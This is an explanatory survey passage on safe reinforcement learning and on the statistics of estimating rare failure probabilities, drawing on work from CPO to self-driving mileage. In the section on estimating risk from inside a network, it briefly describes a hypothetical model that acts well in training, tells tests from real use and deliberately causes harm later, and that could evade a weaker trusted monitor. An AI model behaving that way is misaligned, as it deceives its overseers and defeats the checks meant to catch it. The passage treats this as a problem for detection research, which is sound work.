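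Yu and colleagues go further with DOPE+, which keeps the hard violation at zero in problems with finitely many states. The algorithm adds a margin to the estimated cost of any action it has rarely tried, large enough that a policy within budget on the inflated costs is also within budget on the true ones. The agent must begin with a baseline policy whose expected cost is known to be below the budget, since it would otherwise have no safe way to collect its first data. The bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to the gap between the budget and the baseline's expected cost. With a budget of 25, a baseline with an expected cost of 24 gives a bound five times as large as one with an expected cost of 20.

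A guarantee of "zero violation" holds only with high probability over the data, so there is still a learning error, and it covers only expected cost. The robot from the section on expected cost, which fell down the stairs in one shift out of four and just met the budget, would have a hard violation of zero throughout training.

### A bound on each update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced in 2017, is designed to keep the expected cost within a budget each time the agent updates its policy. It uses data from the old policy to predict how a change would affect the expected cost, and searches for a change that keeps the predicted cost within the budget. The prediction can be wrong because the new policy will visit different states, so CPO also limits the size of the change. It measures this size by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions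 with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, restate the resulting bound. If D is the largest average divergence allowed, the new policy's discounted expected cost is at most

d + √(2D) × γ × a / (1 − γ)².

Here a is the largest amount by which the new policy's choice of action in any one state changes the expected future cost, compared with the old policy's choice. The bound assumes that the algorithm knows the averages exactly and finds a change satisfying both conditions. In practice, the algorithm estimates the averages from samples and replaces the cost constraint with a linear approximation.

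The factor (1 − γ)² makes the bound very loose. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the settings that Bharadhwaj and colleagues use, the last term is about 1,400 × a. Suppose the cost is 1 on first entering a failure state, so that the expected cost is the discounted failure probability, and the new policy raises that probability by 0.1 in some state. The bound then permits an excess of 140, which does not limit the probability because a probability cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 would require a D about 200 million times smaller, and training would practically stop.

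The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case. Measured results are much better than the bound, but CPO still exceeded its 2% limit on all three tasks in the tests by Tangri and Calliess.

### Overestimating the danger

CPO's predictions can overestimate or underestimate an action's danger, and an underestimate can lead to an accident. Bharadhwaj and colleagues try to err towards overestimates. Their algorithm trains a safety critic, a neural network that predicts the probability of failure after each action. An extra term in the training objective raises the prediction for actions that the current policy favours and lowers it for actions already in the data. As a result, the critic tends to overestimate the danger of actions the agent has seldom tried.

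The algorithm uses the critic's estimates in the constraint when it updates the policy, as in CPO, and the agent uses them to screen actions while it is running. The agent takes an action proposed by the policy only if the predicted failure probability is below a threshold. Otherwise the policy proposes another, up to 100 times, after which the agent takes the proposed action with the lowest predicted failure probability. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the difference between the tolerance δ and the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.03 and a previous rate of 0.01, it is 0.0002. If the previous rate was above δ, the threshold is negative, so no action passes and the agent always takes the one with the lowest predicted failure probability.

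The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − β, the failure probability after each update is at most

δ + sampling error − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2D) × γ × a / (1 − γ)²,

where Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the danger. The last term is the one from CPO, and a large enough Δ cancels it. To guarantee this in advance, the paper assumes the largest possible value of a, which it puts at 2. With the experimental settings, Δ must then exceed 28. But Δ is the average error in a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot be more than 2. The guarantee that failures stay within δ therefore does not cover the algorithm as the researchers ran it, although the critic's caution may still help.

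The experiments suggest it does. The five simulated tasks included a car that must avoid traps, a robot arm that pushes a block without toppling it, and a four-legged robot that must not fall. With a tolerance of 0.03, the method reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, at similar or better reward. CPO also came close to zero failures eventually, but took much longer. Even with the tolerance set to zero, there were quite a few failures at first because the critic was still inaccurate. The average rate took about 500 episodes to fall below the chosen threshold, which is a long time if each failure breaks a robot.

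### As safe as the backup

An agent that can hand over control to a backup policy does not have to learn from scratch which actions are dangerous. SAILR, an algorithm by Wagener and colleagues, relies on a backup policy that is known to be safe from the usual starting states but may be useless at the task. For a wheeled robot, the backup policy could be to brake.

Each time the learning policy proposes an action, SAILR estimates how much that action would raise the probability of failure compared with letting the backup act now. If the increase exceeds a threshold θ, the backup takes over. The learning algorithm records the intervention as the end of the episode, with a penalty, and otherwise trains as if there were no constraint. In states where the backup is itself likely to fail, a limit on absolute risk might forbid every action, while SAILR allows any action that is not much riskier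 than the backup.

During training, the discounted failure probability is at most

the backup's estimated failure probability + (θ + u)/(1 − γ),

where u measures how far the estimates can fall short of what their own predictions for the next step imply. This applies to any policy that the learning algorithm proposes, however reckless, because the backup intervenes. With exact estimates and θ = 0, the agent is at least as safe as the backup from the first episode.

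After training, the policy runs without the backup, and the bound on its failure probability has another term. If the penalty for an intervention is 1, this term is how far the policy's score falls below the best attainable score in the training problem. In the theorem, rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the total can reach 100. A policy only 0.1 short of the best score could still have a failure probability 0.1 higher than the bound for training. Safety after deployment thus depends on how well the algorithm has maximised reward, which is hard to check when nobody knows the best score.

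SAILR can also reduce performance. If the best safe policy would trigger an intervention with (discounted) probability 0.1, SAILR may lose up to 20 of the possible 100 points, because the agent never explores where that policy leads.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot rewarded for following a circle partly outside its permitted area, and on a simulated two-legged runner that had to keep one part of its body between two heights. On the runner, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than CPO and two Lagrangian methods, one of which used a conservative critic. After training, it performed about as well as CPO. The theorem doesn't account for the reduction in violations here either, because the runner's threshold was 0.2 when the backup planned ahead with a model. With γ = 0.99, that threshold adds 20 to the bound on a probability, so the bound is uninformative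 because a probability can't exceed 1.

A simpler rule for the runner checked only whether the next step would take the body outside a slightly narrower range. It prevented every violation during training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe when run without intervention. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the rule sometimes blocked every available action, a case their theorem excludes. Suppose one route is safe but earns nothing, while another earns 1 point and then leads to a place where every action is unsafe. With an intervention penalty of 0.1, the second route scores about 0.9, so the agent learns to take it. The backup keeps the agent safe during training but is absent afterwards, so a perfect safety record in training is weak evidence that a policy will be safe without the same protection.

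### Staying near the limit, from simulation to hardware

The method in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* needs no backup. At each update, it finds the direction that would raise reward fastest, then moves the policy in the closest direction that it estimates will satisfy the constraint. If the policy is already over the limit, the chosen direction has to reduce the excess.

The theorem covers K successive updates, where β₁ is the probability that the estimates at a single update are badly wrong. If the first policy is within the limit, then with probability at least 1 − Kβ₁ no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a margin c. The error probabilities add up, so β₁ = 0.001 gives no guarantee over 1,000 updates. If the first policy is over the limit, the excess of later policies shrinks towards c as training goes on. The margin c depends on random error in the estimates,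 which shrinks as the agent runs more episodes per update, and on any systematic bias that extra episodes don't reduce. The theorem also assumes that the constraint changes smoothly with the policy's parameters, that the steps are small, and that an acceptable direction always exists.

If a learning algorithm guarantees only that its policy will exceed the limit by at most c, a designer who wants no excess can lower the limit by c in advance. With c = 0.01, this works for a limit of 25 on expected cost, which becomes 24.99. But a limit of 0.001 on the probability of failure would become −0.009, which no policy can meet.

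A small margin requires a lot of data because the algorithm has to estimate the effect of every policy parameter. Suppose a network has 100,000 parameters, each component of the gradient estimate lies between −1 and 1, and the designer wants an estimation error of 0.01 and a total learning error of 0.05 over 1,000 updates. The formula then requires about 46 billion episodes per update.

The experiments used far fewer. In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot learned to walk, squat and crawl in ten-second episodes, making 50 decisions a second. While walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres above the ground, keep its tilt within set angles and stay balanced over its feet. While squatting, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground, and while crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 0.2 metres. In walking, the method had substantially fewer violations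 than PPO, a standard algorithm without constraints, and eventually earned a similar reward. In squatting, it was safer than both CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well, but only with the right penalty, which differed from task to task.

The second robot was a Crazyflie, a small drone. It had to avoid obstacles, some of which flew towards it, and reach a target that moved every five seconds. The violation rate again stayed low throughout training, and the reward was comparable to PPO's. The policies for both robots then ran on real hardware without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

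According to the paper, the experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of episodes or the size of the steps, and there is no tight estimate of the biases in the algorithm's predictions. The robots were also safer than the theorem would guarantee. All the training took place in simulation, so the theorem would apply only to the simulator even if every condition held. Measurements are needed to determine whether a real humanoid falls as rarely as a simulated one.

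### What each guarantee requires

The table includes two definitions from earlier sections, a limit on CVaR and a ban on any failure. The CVaR limit needs no separate theorem, because an expected cost of at most αd guarantees a CVaR of at most d. For the ban, the table lists Castellano and colleagues' calculation of how many samples it takes to reveal every possible transition.

| Definition of safety | Source of the guarantee | Promise | Required assumptions |
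|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted expected cost | CPO | After each update, at most d plus an error term | Exact averages; a small change that meets the predicted limit |
| Expected cost | *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | With high probability, within d for every policy run | Normal noise; a known bound on model error; a policy safe in every plausible model |
| Expected cost | Yu and colleagues | With high probability, within d in every training episode | Finitely many states; a baseline policy with a known cost below d |
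| CVaR | Either of the two expected-cost theorems above, with budget αd | With high probability, CVaR at most d | The same, with the smaller budget |
| Discounted failure probability | Bharadhwaj and colleagues | With high probability, at most δ plus error terms after each update | A signal when the agent fails; a critic that overestimates danger by enough |
| Discounted failure probability | Wagener and colleagues | Close to the backup's, both during and after training | A backup safe from the start; good risk estimates; always an action that is not blocked; near-optimal training |
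| Failure probability or expected cost | *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* | With high probability, never far above the limit if the first policy is safe | Very many episodes per update; small biases; small steps |
| No possible failure | Castellano and colleagues | With high probability, the model contains every possible transition | Finitely many states; a known minimum probability for possible transitions; samples of every action in every state |

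The last row has an awkward requirement. To sample every action in every state, the agent has to try the fatal ones too.

### Failures that nobody can afford to observe

The safety critic has the same problem. As Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that learns about danger only from its own failures has to fail a few times. This is acceptable when failure means a block toppling in a simulator, but not when the failure is too severe to allow even once.

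Better exploration cannot solve this problem. Suppose a warehouse has an unlabelled switch that either speeds up a conveyor belt or starts a fire. Until someone presses it, the data are the same in both cases. An algorithm that presses the switch with probability p therefore causes a fire with probability p in the second case, while one that never presses it never gets the faster belt in the first. To avoid this tradeoff, the agent needs information about the switch from a source other than pressing it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* accordingly calls safe exploration without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed".

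Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can consult a mentor. In each round, the agent's payoff is the probability that its action avoids catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking for help in a constant fraction of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule that is simple enough to learn, and the agent can transfer what it learns to similar situations, then both the share of rounds in which it asks and its shortfall compared with the mentor approach zero.

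The agent learns from the mentor instead of by trial and error, so it never has to see a catastrophe. But its safety is relative to the mentor's, much as SAILR's safety is relative to that of the backup. A mentor who doesn't know what the switch does can't help. The assumption about similar situations also matters a lot, because two switches may look alike and do very different things.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) relies on prior beliefs instead. The learner assigns a prior probability to each of many theories of how the world works and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Because the true theory is unknown, the learner searches for theories that predict a high probability of harm but are still plausible, and uses their predictions to bound the risk.

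In a simple version of the argument, the agent rejects any action whose probability of harm exceeds ε under at least one theory with a posterior probability of at least q. If the true theory has prior probability w, the probability that its posterior probability ever falls below q is at most q/w. For w = 0.01 and q = 0.0005, this bound is 0.05, so with probability at least 0.95, no action the agent takes has a true probability of harm above ε. The ratio q/w is again the learning error β, but here the agent can meet the bound without having observed any harm.

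The bound applies only if the true theory is on the list from the start, and that theory also needs a reasonable prior weight. If its prior is one in a million, the agent has to take into account every theory with a posterior above one in 20 million to keep the same β. Among so many theories, there will probably be one in which almost any action starts a fire, so the agent may do nothing. Searching a large set of theories for the most alarming plausible one is also a hard computation, and turning the result into a practical safeguard remains an open problem.

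## Estimating a small failure probability

When no theorem bounds a trained policy's failure probability, an evaluator has to estimate it by running the policy and counting failures. A limit on failure probability suits catastrophes better than a limit on average cost, but it protects people only if the tolerated probability is small, and a policy that meets such a limit will rarely fail during testing. An evaluator can often estimate an average cost from a few dozen episodes, but needs millions to check that a failure probability is below one in a million.

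### The rule of three

Suppose a policy completes n independent episodes without failing. If its failure probability is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the evaluator rules out any p that would make this chance smaller than 0.05. The largest remaining value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a fleet of 100 warehouse robots that each work one shift a day.

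| Shifts without a fall | 95% upper bound | Time for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 1 day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 8 years |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 82 years |

A policy that never fails in 100 episodes, the test length Tetteh and Fleming used, could still have a failure probability of 2.9%, 29 times that of policy C. The third row shows the limit per shift that would keep the risk of a fall over 1,000 shifts below 1%.

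The 95% confidence level describes the test, not the policy. A policy that fails more often than the bound passes the test less than 5% of the time. If engineers test 20 policies that are all slightly too dangerous, about one will pass. Engineers who try many candidates and keep one that had no failures should test it again on new episodes.

A policy also has to be much safer than the tolerance to have a good chance of passing. With a tolerance of 0.001, the test takes 3,000 shifts. A policy that fails in one shift out of 10,000 is ten times safer than required but still has a 26% chance of falling at least once during the test. The evaluator can plan a longer test that permits one or two failures, since the upper bound is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

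The rule depends on the episodes being independent. In the earlier example, one robot in 1,000 has a faulty sensor and falls in every shift. If engineers ran ten robots for 300 shifts each, they would have a 99% chance of seeing no fall, because the 3,000 shifts would sample only ten sensors.

### Relative error

An evaluator who wants to know the failure probability, and not only an upper bound, needs to see many failures. In n independent episodes, the observed share of failures has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error,

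√((1 − p)/(np)).

For small p, the relative error of the estimate is about one over the square root of the expected number of failures. Policy C falls about ten times in 10,000 shifts, so its relative error is about 32%. Reducing that to 10% takes about 100 falls, or 100,000 shifts. At a failure probability of one in a million, the same precision takes 100 million shifts.

The relative error of a mean cost estimated from n samples is σ/(μ√n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. If a robot bumps into things 20 times a shift on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the error is 10% after only 25 shifts. Every shift provides information about bumps, but falls are so rare that almost no shift provides direct information about them.

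The mean loses this advantage when rare failures account for most of the cost. Policy B's cost is 100 if the robot falls and zero otherwise, so estimates of its mean cost and its failure probability have the same relative error. After 100 shifts that error is about 100%, and there is a 37% chance that the evaluator has seen no falls and estimates the mean cost at zero.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, make the same point about standard bounds on an average, which require a number of episodes that grows with the square of the largest possible loss. They imagine a car company that considers one crash bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. The standard bound then requires 10¹⁶ times as many one-mile trips as it would if a crash mattered no more than an ordinary mile. If the loss assigned to a catastrophe is large enough, expected cost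 is therefore as impractical to measure as a small probability.

### Estimates at a strict tolerance

Learning algorithms face this problem during training because they have to estimate whether the current policy meets its constraint and which changes would help. Tangri and Calliess analyse three ways to enforce a limit of α on the probability that the episode cost exceeds d. For each, they calculate how the relative variance (the square of the relative error) depends on the number of episodes n.

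| What the algorithm limits | Relative variance is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Share of episodes over the limit | 1/(pn), where p is the true share |
| CVaR | 1/(αn) |
| Cantelli score, from the mean and variance | 1/(fn), where f is the share of episodes with any cost |

Suppose that n is 1,000 and the policy is exactly at its limit. Ignoring constant factors, the relative variance of the first two estimates is 1/20 at α = 0.02 and 5 at α = 0.0002, where the noise is larger than the quantity being estimated. For a robot that uses energy in every episode, the relative variance of the third estimate is 1/1,000 at both tolerances. The first two estimates depend on the few worst episodes, while the mean and variance use all of them.

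The same rates apply to the gradient. When Tangri and Calliess tightened the tolerance in tests on the icy grid, the relative variances of the first two estimates rose, while that of the Cantelli estimate stayed flat. During training on the energy-saving task, the share of episodes over the limit also varied less under their algorithm, Canary, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.42 under CPO and about 2 under the two CVaR algorithms.

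The comparison favours costs that accumulate gradually, such as energy use, and a stable estimator for those costs does not solve the problem of measuring sudden catastrophes. Tangri and Calliess assume that episode costs vary only to a limited extent relative to their average, which is less plausible when falls are rare. Policy C has bumps in every shift, so f is 1, but all of the variance in its cost comes from falls. In 100 shifts, there is a 90% chance of no fall. The evaluator would then measure a standard deviation of zero and a Cantelli score of 5, well within a limit of 25, although the true score at α = 0.01 is 36.5.

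### Software for aircraft

Engineers encountered these limits long before anyone deployed learned policies. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as flight controls, whose probability of failure typically must be at most 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, the average time to a failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure, which would give only a rough estimate of the failure probability.

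They then examined two ways to avoid so much testing. In the first, engineers record how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs and extrapolate the trend. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Extrapolation also assumes that the trend holds far beyond the data. Engineers who do not trust the trend have to restart their count of failure-free episodes after every fix, or whenever they retrain a policy.

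The second approach runs three separately written versions of a program and follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the probability of failure in an hour is then about 10⁻⁸. If the failures are not independent, the hourly probability could be from zero to about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, perhaps because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

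Testing cannot confirm independence at these rates, although it can refute it. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low. Similarly, multiplying the failure rates of a learned policy and a separate safety monitor is justified only if the monitor is no more likely to fail in the situations where the policy does.

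Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They do not pursue this case because flight software has to process many inputs every second. A fast simulator can similarly shorten the testing of a learned policy, but the result then describes failures in the simulator.

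### Test driving

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. If R is the probability of driving a mile without failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence level K is

n = ln(1 − K)/ln(R).

This formula is the exact form of the rule of three when K = 0.95. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The formula gives 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, and 422 million at 99%.

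Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far longer. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the evaluator would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years with the same fleet. Safer cars would have to drive even farther before 96 deaths occurred. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show a rate no higher than that.

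Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not use test driving to demonstrate safety from fatal crashes before releasing their cars. Ten years later, Waymo has driven about the distance they calculated, but mostly while running its robotaxi service. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 271 million miles without a driver and the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. This does not show that the cars passed the 275-million-mile test, which requires zero deaths. The test also applies to a single fixed system, and if engineers update the software along the way, the miles are divided among several systems.

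Data from a single city can be enough to show a reduction in common crashes but not in the most serious ones. Waymo (2026) reports that in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 94% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, both statistically significant. Over the same distance, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have a 30% chance of having none, so even a perfect record on serious crashes in Atlanta would be weak evidence that the cars are safer. More data are available when cities are combined. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles in five cities. That is strong evidence of an improvement over human drivers on those routes, but the public had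 to share the road with the cars for all those miles before it was available.

### Testing dangerous situations more often

An evaluator who can choose the test conditions does not have to wait for dangerous ones to occur. Importance sampling tests them more often than they arise in practice and then corrects for the difference. Let P(x) be the probability that an episode starts in situation x in normal use, and Q(x) the probability that the evaluator chooses for the test. With cᵢ = 1 if test episode i fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

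p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

A situation that is 50 times as common in the test as in normal use counts for a fiftieth as much. The estimate is correct on average for any Q that includes every situation in which the policy can fail.

Suppose that policy C falls only on wet floors, which occur in 1% of shifts, and that it falls in a tenth of those shifts. Its failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The evaluator wets the floor in half of 1,000 test shifts and sees about 50 falls. Each fall is weighted by the frequency of wet floors in normal shifts divided by their frequency in the test, which is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is therefore 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.001, with a relative error of 14%. Ordinary testing would produce about one fall in 1,000 shifts and would need about 53,000 shifts to be as accurate.

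The gain from importance sampling depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the robot also falls in one dry shift out of 2,000, which raises its true failure probability to about 0.0015. The test includes about 500 dry shifts, so there is a 78% chance that none of them has a fall. In that case, the evaluator will probably estimate about 0.001 again. If a dry fall occurs, its weight is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, which is 99 times the weight of a wet fall, and it roughly triples the estimate. Importance sampling can therefore give estimates that are usually too low and occasionally far too high.

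Uesato and colleagues show that the best Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x), where f(x) is the probability of failure when an episode starts in situation x. If the robot falls only on wet floors, the evaluator should test only on wet floors, and ordinary testing would need about 111 times as many shifts. If the robot also falls in one of every 2,000 dry shifts, seven-eighths of the test shifts should be on dry floors, and ordinary testing would need only 2.3 times as many. Importance sampling therefore works well when failures are concentrated in a few recognisable situations, but helps little when they are spread thinly across ordinary ones.

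### Learning where a policy fails

The best Q depends on f, which the evaluator does not know. Learning f from the finished policy would take many failures, but that policy rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues instead learn f from the agent's weaker policies from earlier in training, which fail more often. A neural network receives the starting situation, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration, and predicts whether the episode will fail. The network is useful as long as it identifies which situations are relatively dangerous, even if it gets the overall failure rate wrong. The training records already exist, so this step requires no new episodes.

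They tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the first, a car drives on randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. In the second, a humanoid robot must stay standing from a random initial pose and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. The humanoid trained for just under 300,000 episodes, after which a typical policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator would have to run that policy for about 330,000 episodes, more than it was trained for, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

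| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, ordinary sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, using the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure probability, ordinary sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure probability, using the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the median speed-ups were 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. To find a failure, the method draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random and runs only the one that the predictor rates most dangerous. For the humanoid, this reduced the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The last two rows give the number of episodes needed to come within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time. These gains were smaller, at 14-fold and 34-fold, because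 estimating the probability requires covering all of an agent's weak spots rather than finding just one.

A simpler search reruns the situations in which the agent failed during training. On the humanoid, this often did better than random testing. It found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle all the poses it had failed from in training, though it still failed from others.

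Better estimates also help engineers choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved at different points in training. After about 500,000 episodes of ordinary testing, 36 of them had never fallen, so the test could not rank those 36. The policy chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by ordinary testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so picking the latest version would not have been a good substitute.

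The method relies on the finished policy failing in situations similar to those where the weaker ones failed. If training replaces old faults with a new one, the predictor may rate the dangerous situations as safe, and the estimate will usually be too low, as with the dry floors. Uesato and colleagues note that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate danger, which provides some protection. They also suggest running ordinary tests alongside and using the estimate from those tests if they produce several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it does not help when the unexpected failures are too rare for ordinary tests to find.

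### Estimating risk from inside the network

Every method described so far has to observe failures to produce an estimate above zero. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate the probability of failure from a network's internal calculations, without finding an input that causes one. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm. A second network, the catastrophe detector, takes each suggestion as input and outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The method would estimate how often the detector outputs 1 over a given distribution of requests.

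A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, the activations, into another. Instead of following individual inputs, the simplest version of the method follows a normal distribution through the layers:

1. Describe the inputs by their means, variances and correlations.
2. Calculate the means, variances and correlations that the next layer would produce from such inputs.
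3. Treat the result as a normal distribution again, and repeat for every layer of the assistant and the detector.
4. Read off the probability that the final output is 1.

For example, suppose the detector outputs 1 when the sum of two activations exceeds 8, and each activation is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the activations are independent, the probability of this output is about one in 130 million. A million random inputs would almost certainly include no such case, but the probability can be calculated without observing one. If the two activations always have the same value, the probability is about one in 32,000, or 4,000 times higher. The method can therefore detect risks that sampling would miss, but its estimate depends heavily on how accurately the correlations are modeled.

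The Alignment Research Center describes a more extreme case, a detector that reacts only if 20 features are active together. If each is active 1% of the time, multiplying gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. But multiplying assumes that the features are independent, which is the assumption Butler and Finelli warned about. A common cause that activated all 20 could make the true probability enormously higher.

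Following the layers one at a time can miss such common causes. In one of the center's examples, the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second calculates the same function again and checks that the answers match, which they always do. A method that keeps no record of how the first answer was calculated treats the two as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match. The center considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, partly for this reason, and thinks a better method would have to model all the layers together. In its experiments, methods of this kind had not outperformed importance sampling.

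No efficient method is likely to estimate these probabilities accurately for every network, because the general problem is at least NP-hard. The center has the more modest goal of detecting a model that behaves well in training but would deliberately cause harm afterwards. Such a model would have to distinguish tests from real use, and would presumably make occasional mistakes. Its probability of a catastrophic action during testing might be tiny but still much higher than that of a harmless model, so even a rough estimate could be enough to distinguish the two. This requires a detector with at least some chance of recognising the harmful action. The center proposes using a weaker, trusted AI system with more time to examine each suggestion, but acknowledges that a more capable model might find actions that the weaker one could never recognise as harmful.

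### When use differs from testing

A test result applies directly only to episodes like those in the test, but the evaluator can easily correct for some differences without running another shift. If the policy falls only on wet floors and wet floors become five times as common, its failure probability rises from 0.001 to 0.005. More generally, if the policy behaves the same way in the same situation, and no situation is more than r times as common in use as in the test, its failure probability in use is at most r times that in the test.

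No such factor exists for situations that the test left out. If they make up a share s of real episodes, and the mix of other episodes is unchanged, the best general bound is

P(failure in use) ≤ s + (1 − s) × P(failure in the test).

Suppose the robots complete three million test shifts without a fall. The upper bound on the probability of a fall in a test shift is then one in a million. If one real shift in 1,000 involves something the test never included, such as a power cut, the upper bound for real shifts is about one in 1,000. Another three million test shifts of the same kind would hardly change that.

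Importance sampling has the same limitation, because the formula requires the evaluator to know P(x), how often each situation occurs in use. Uesato and colleagues chose to search only among tracks and poses from the distribution they had defined, so their failure probabilities do not cover other tracks or a push from behind. Driving on real roads avoids the errors of a simulator but still covers only some conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz have pointed out that Waymo's data come entirely from urban roads that the company had mapped in advance.

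Language models receive far more requests in use than in testing, which makes the problem worse. If a million test prompts produce no harmful answers, the upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer is three in a million. That would allow 3,000 harmful answers in a billion requests, even if users sent the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Some users will also search for prompts that produce harmful answers, possibly with more resources than the testers had.

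The Alignment Research Center suggests widening the test distribution by adding noise to ordinary inputs or by having other AI systems write realistic dangerous ones. Completely random inputs would include every possible failure, but nearly all of these inputs would be nonsense, and a low failure rate on nonsense is weak evidence about real requests. Widening the distribution also fails if a model causes harm only on an input that testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts someone will solve later. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of harm on the test distribution could then be zero. The center hopes to predict future inputs at least as well as the model can, which it considers closely related to the unsolved problem of extracting a model's knowledge.

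## Objections to a fixed probability threshold

Critics could object to a fixed limit on a policy's failure probability even if an evaluator could measure that probability exactly. One objection is that a yes-or-no failure label ignores severity, as an earlier section explained. Other objections would apply even if every failure were equally bad.

### No credit for extra safety

Suppose a robot can follow a safe policy, which earns 6 and never fails, or a reckless one, which earns 10 and fails with probability 0.1. The limit on the probability of failure is δ = 0.01. Always following the reckless policy would break this limit, but the robot may choose between the two policies at random at the start of each episode. If it picks the reckless policy with probability q, it fails with probability 0.1q and earns 6 + 4q on average. The best permitted choice is q = 0.1, which on average earns 6.4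 and fails in one episode out of 100.

Always running the safe policy would have prevented all of those failures and lowered the average reward by 0.4 points per episode. The robot has no reason to do this, because the constraint does not reward reducing risk below δ. If the reckless policy earned 6.001 points instead of 10, the robot would still run it 10% of the time, and would fail in 1% of episodes to gain an average of 0.0001 points per episode.

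Limits on expected cost have the same defect, as in the earlier example of the robot that drove fast in a quarter of its shifts. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes optimal policies under such limits as mixtures of policies that exceed the limit but earn more reward and policies that meet it but earn less.

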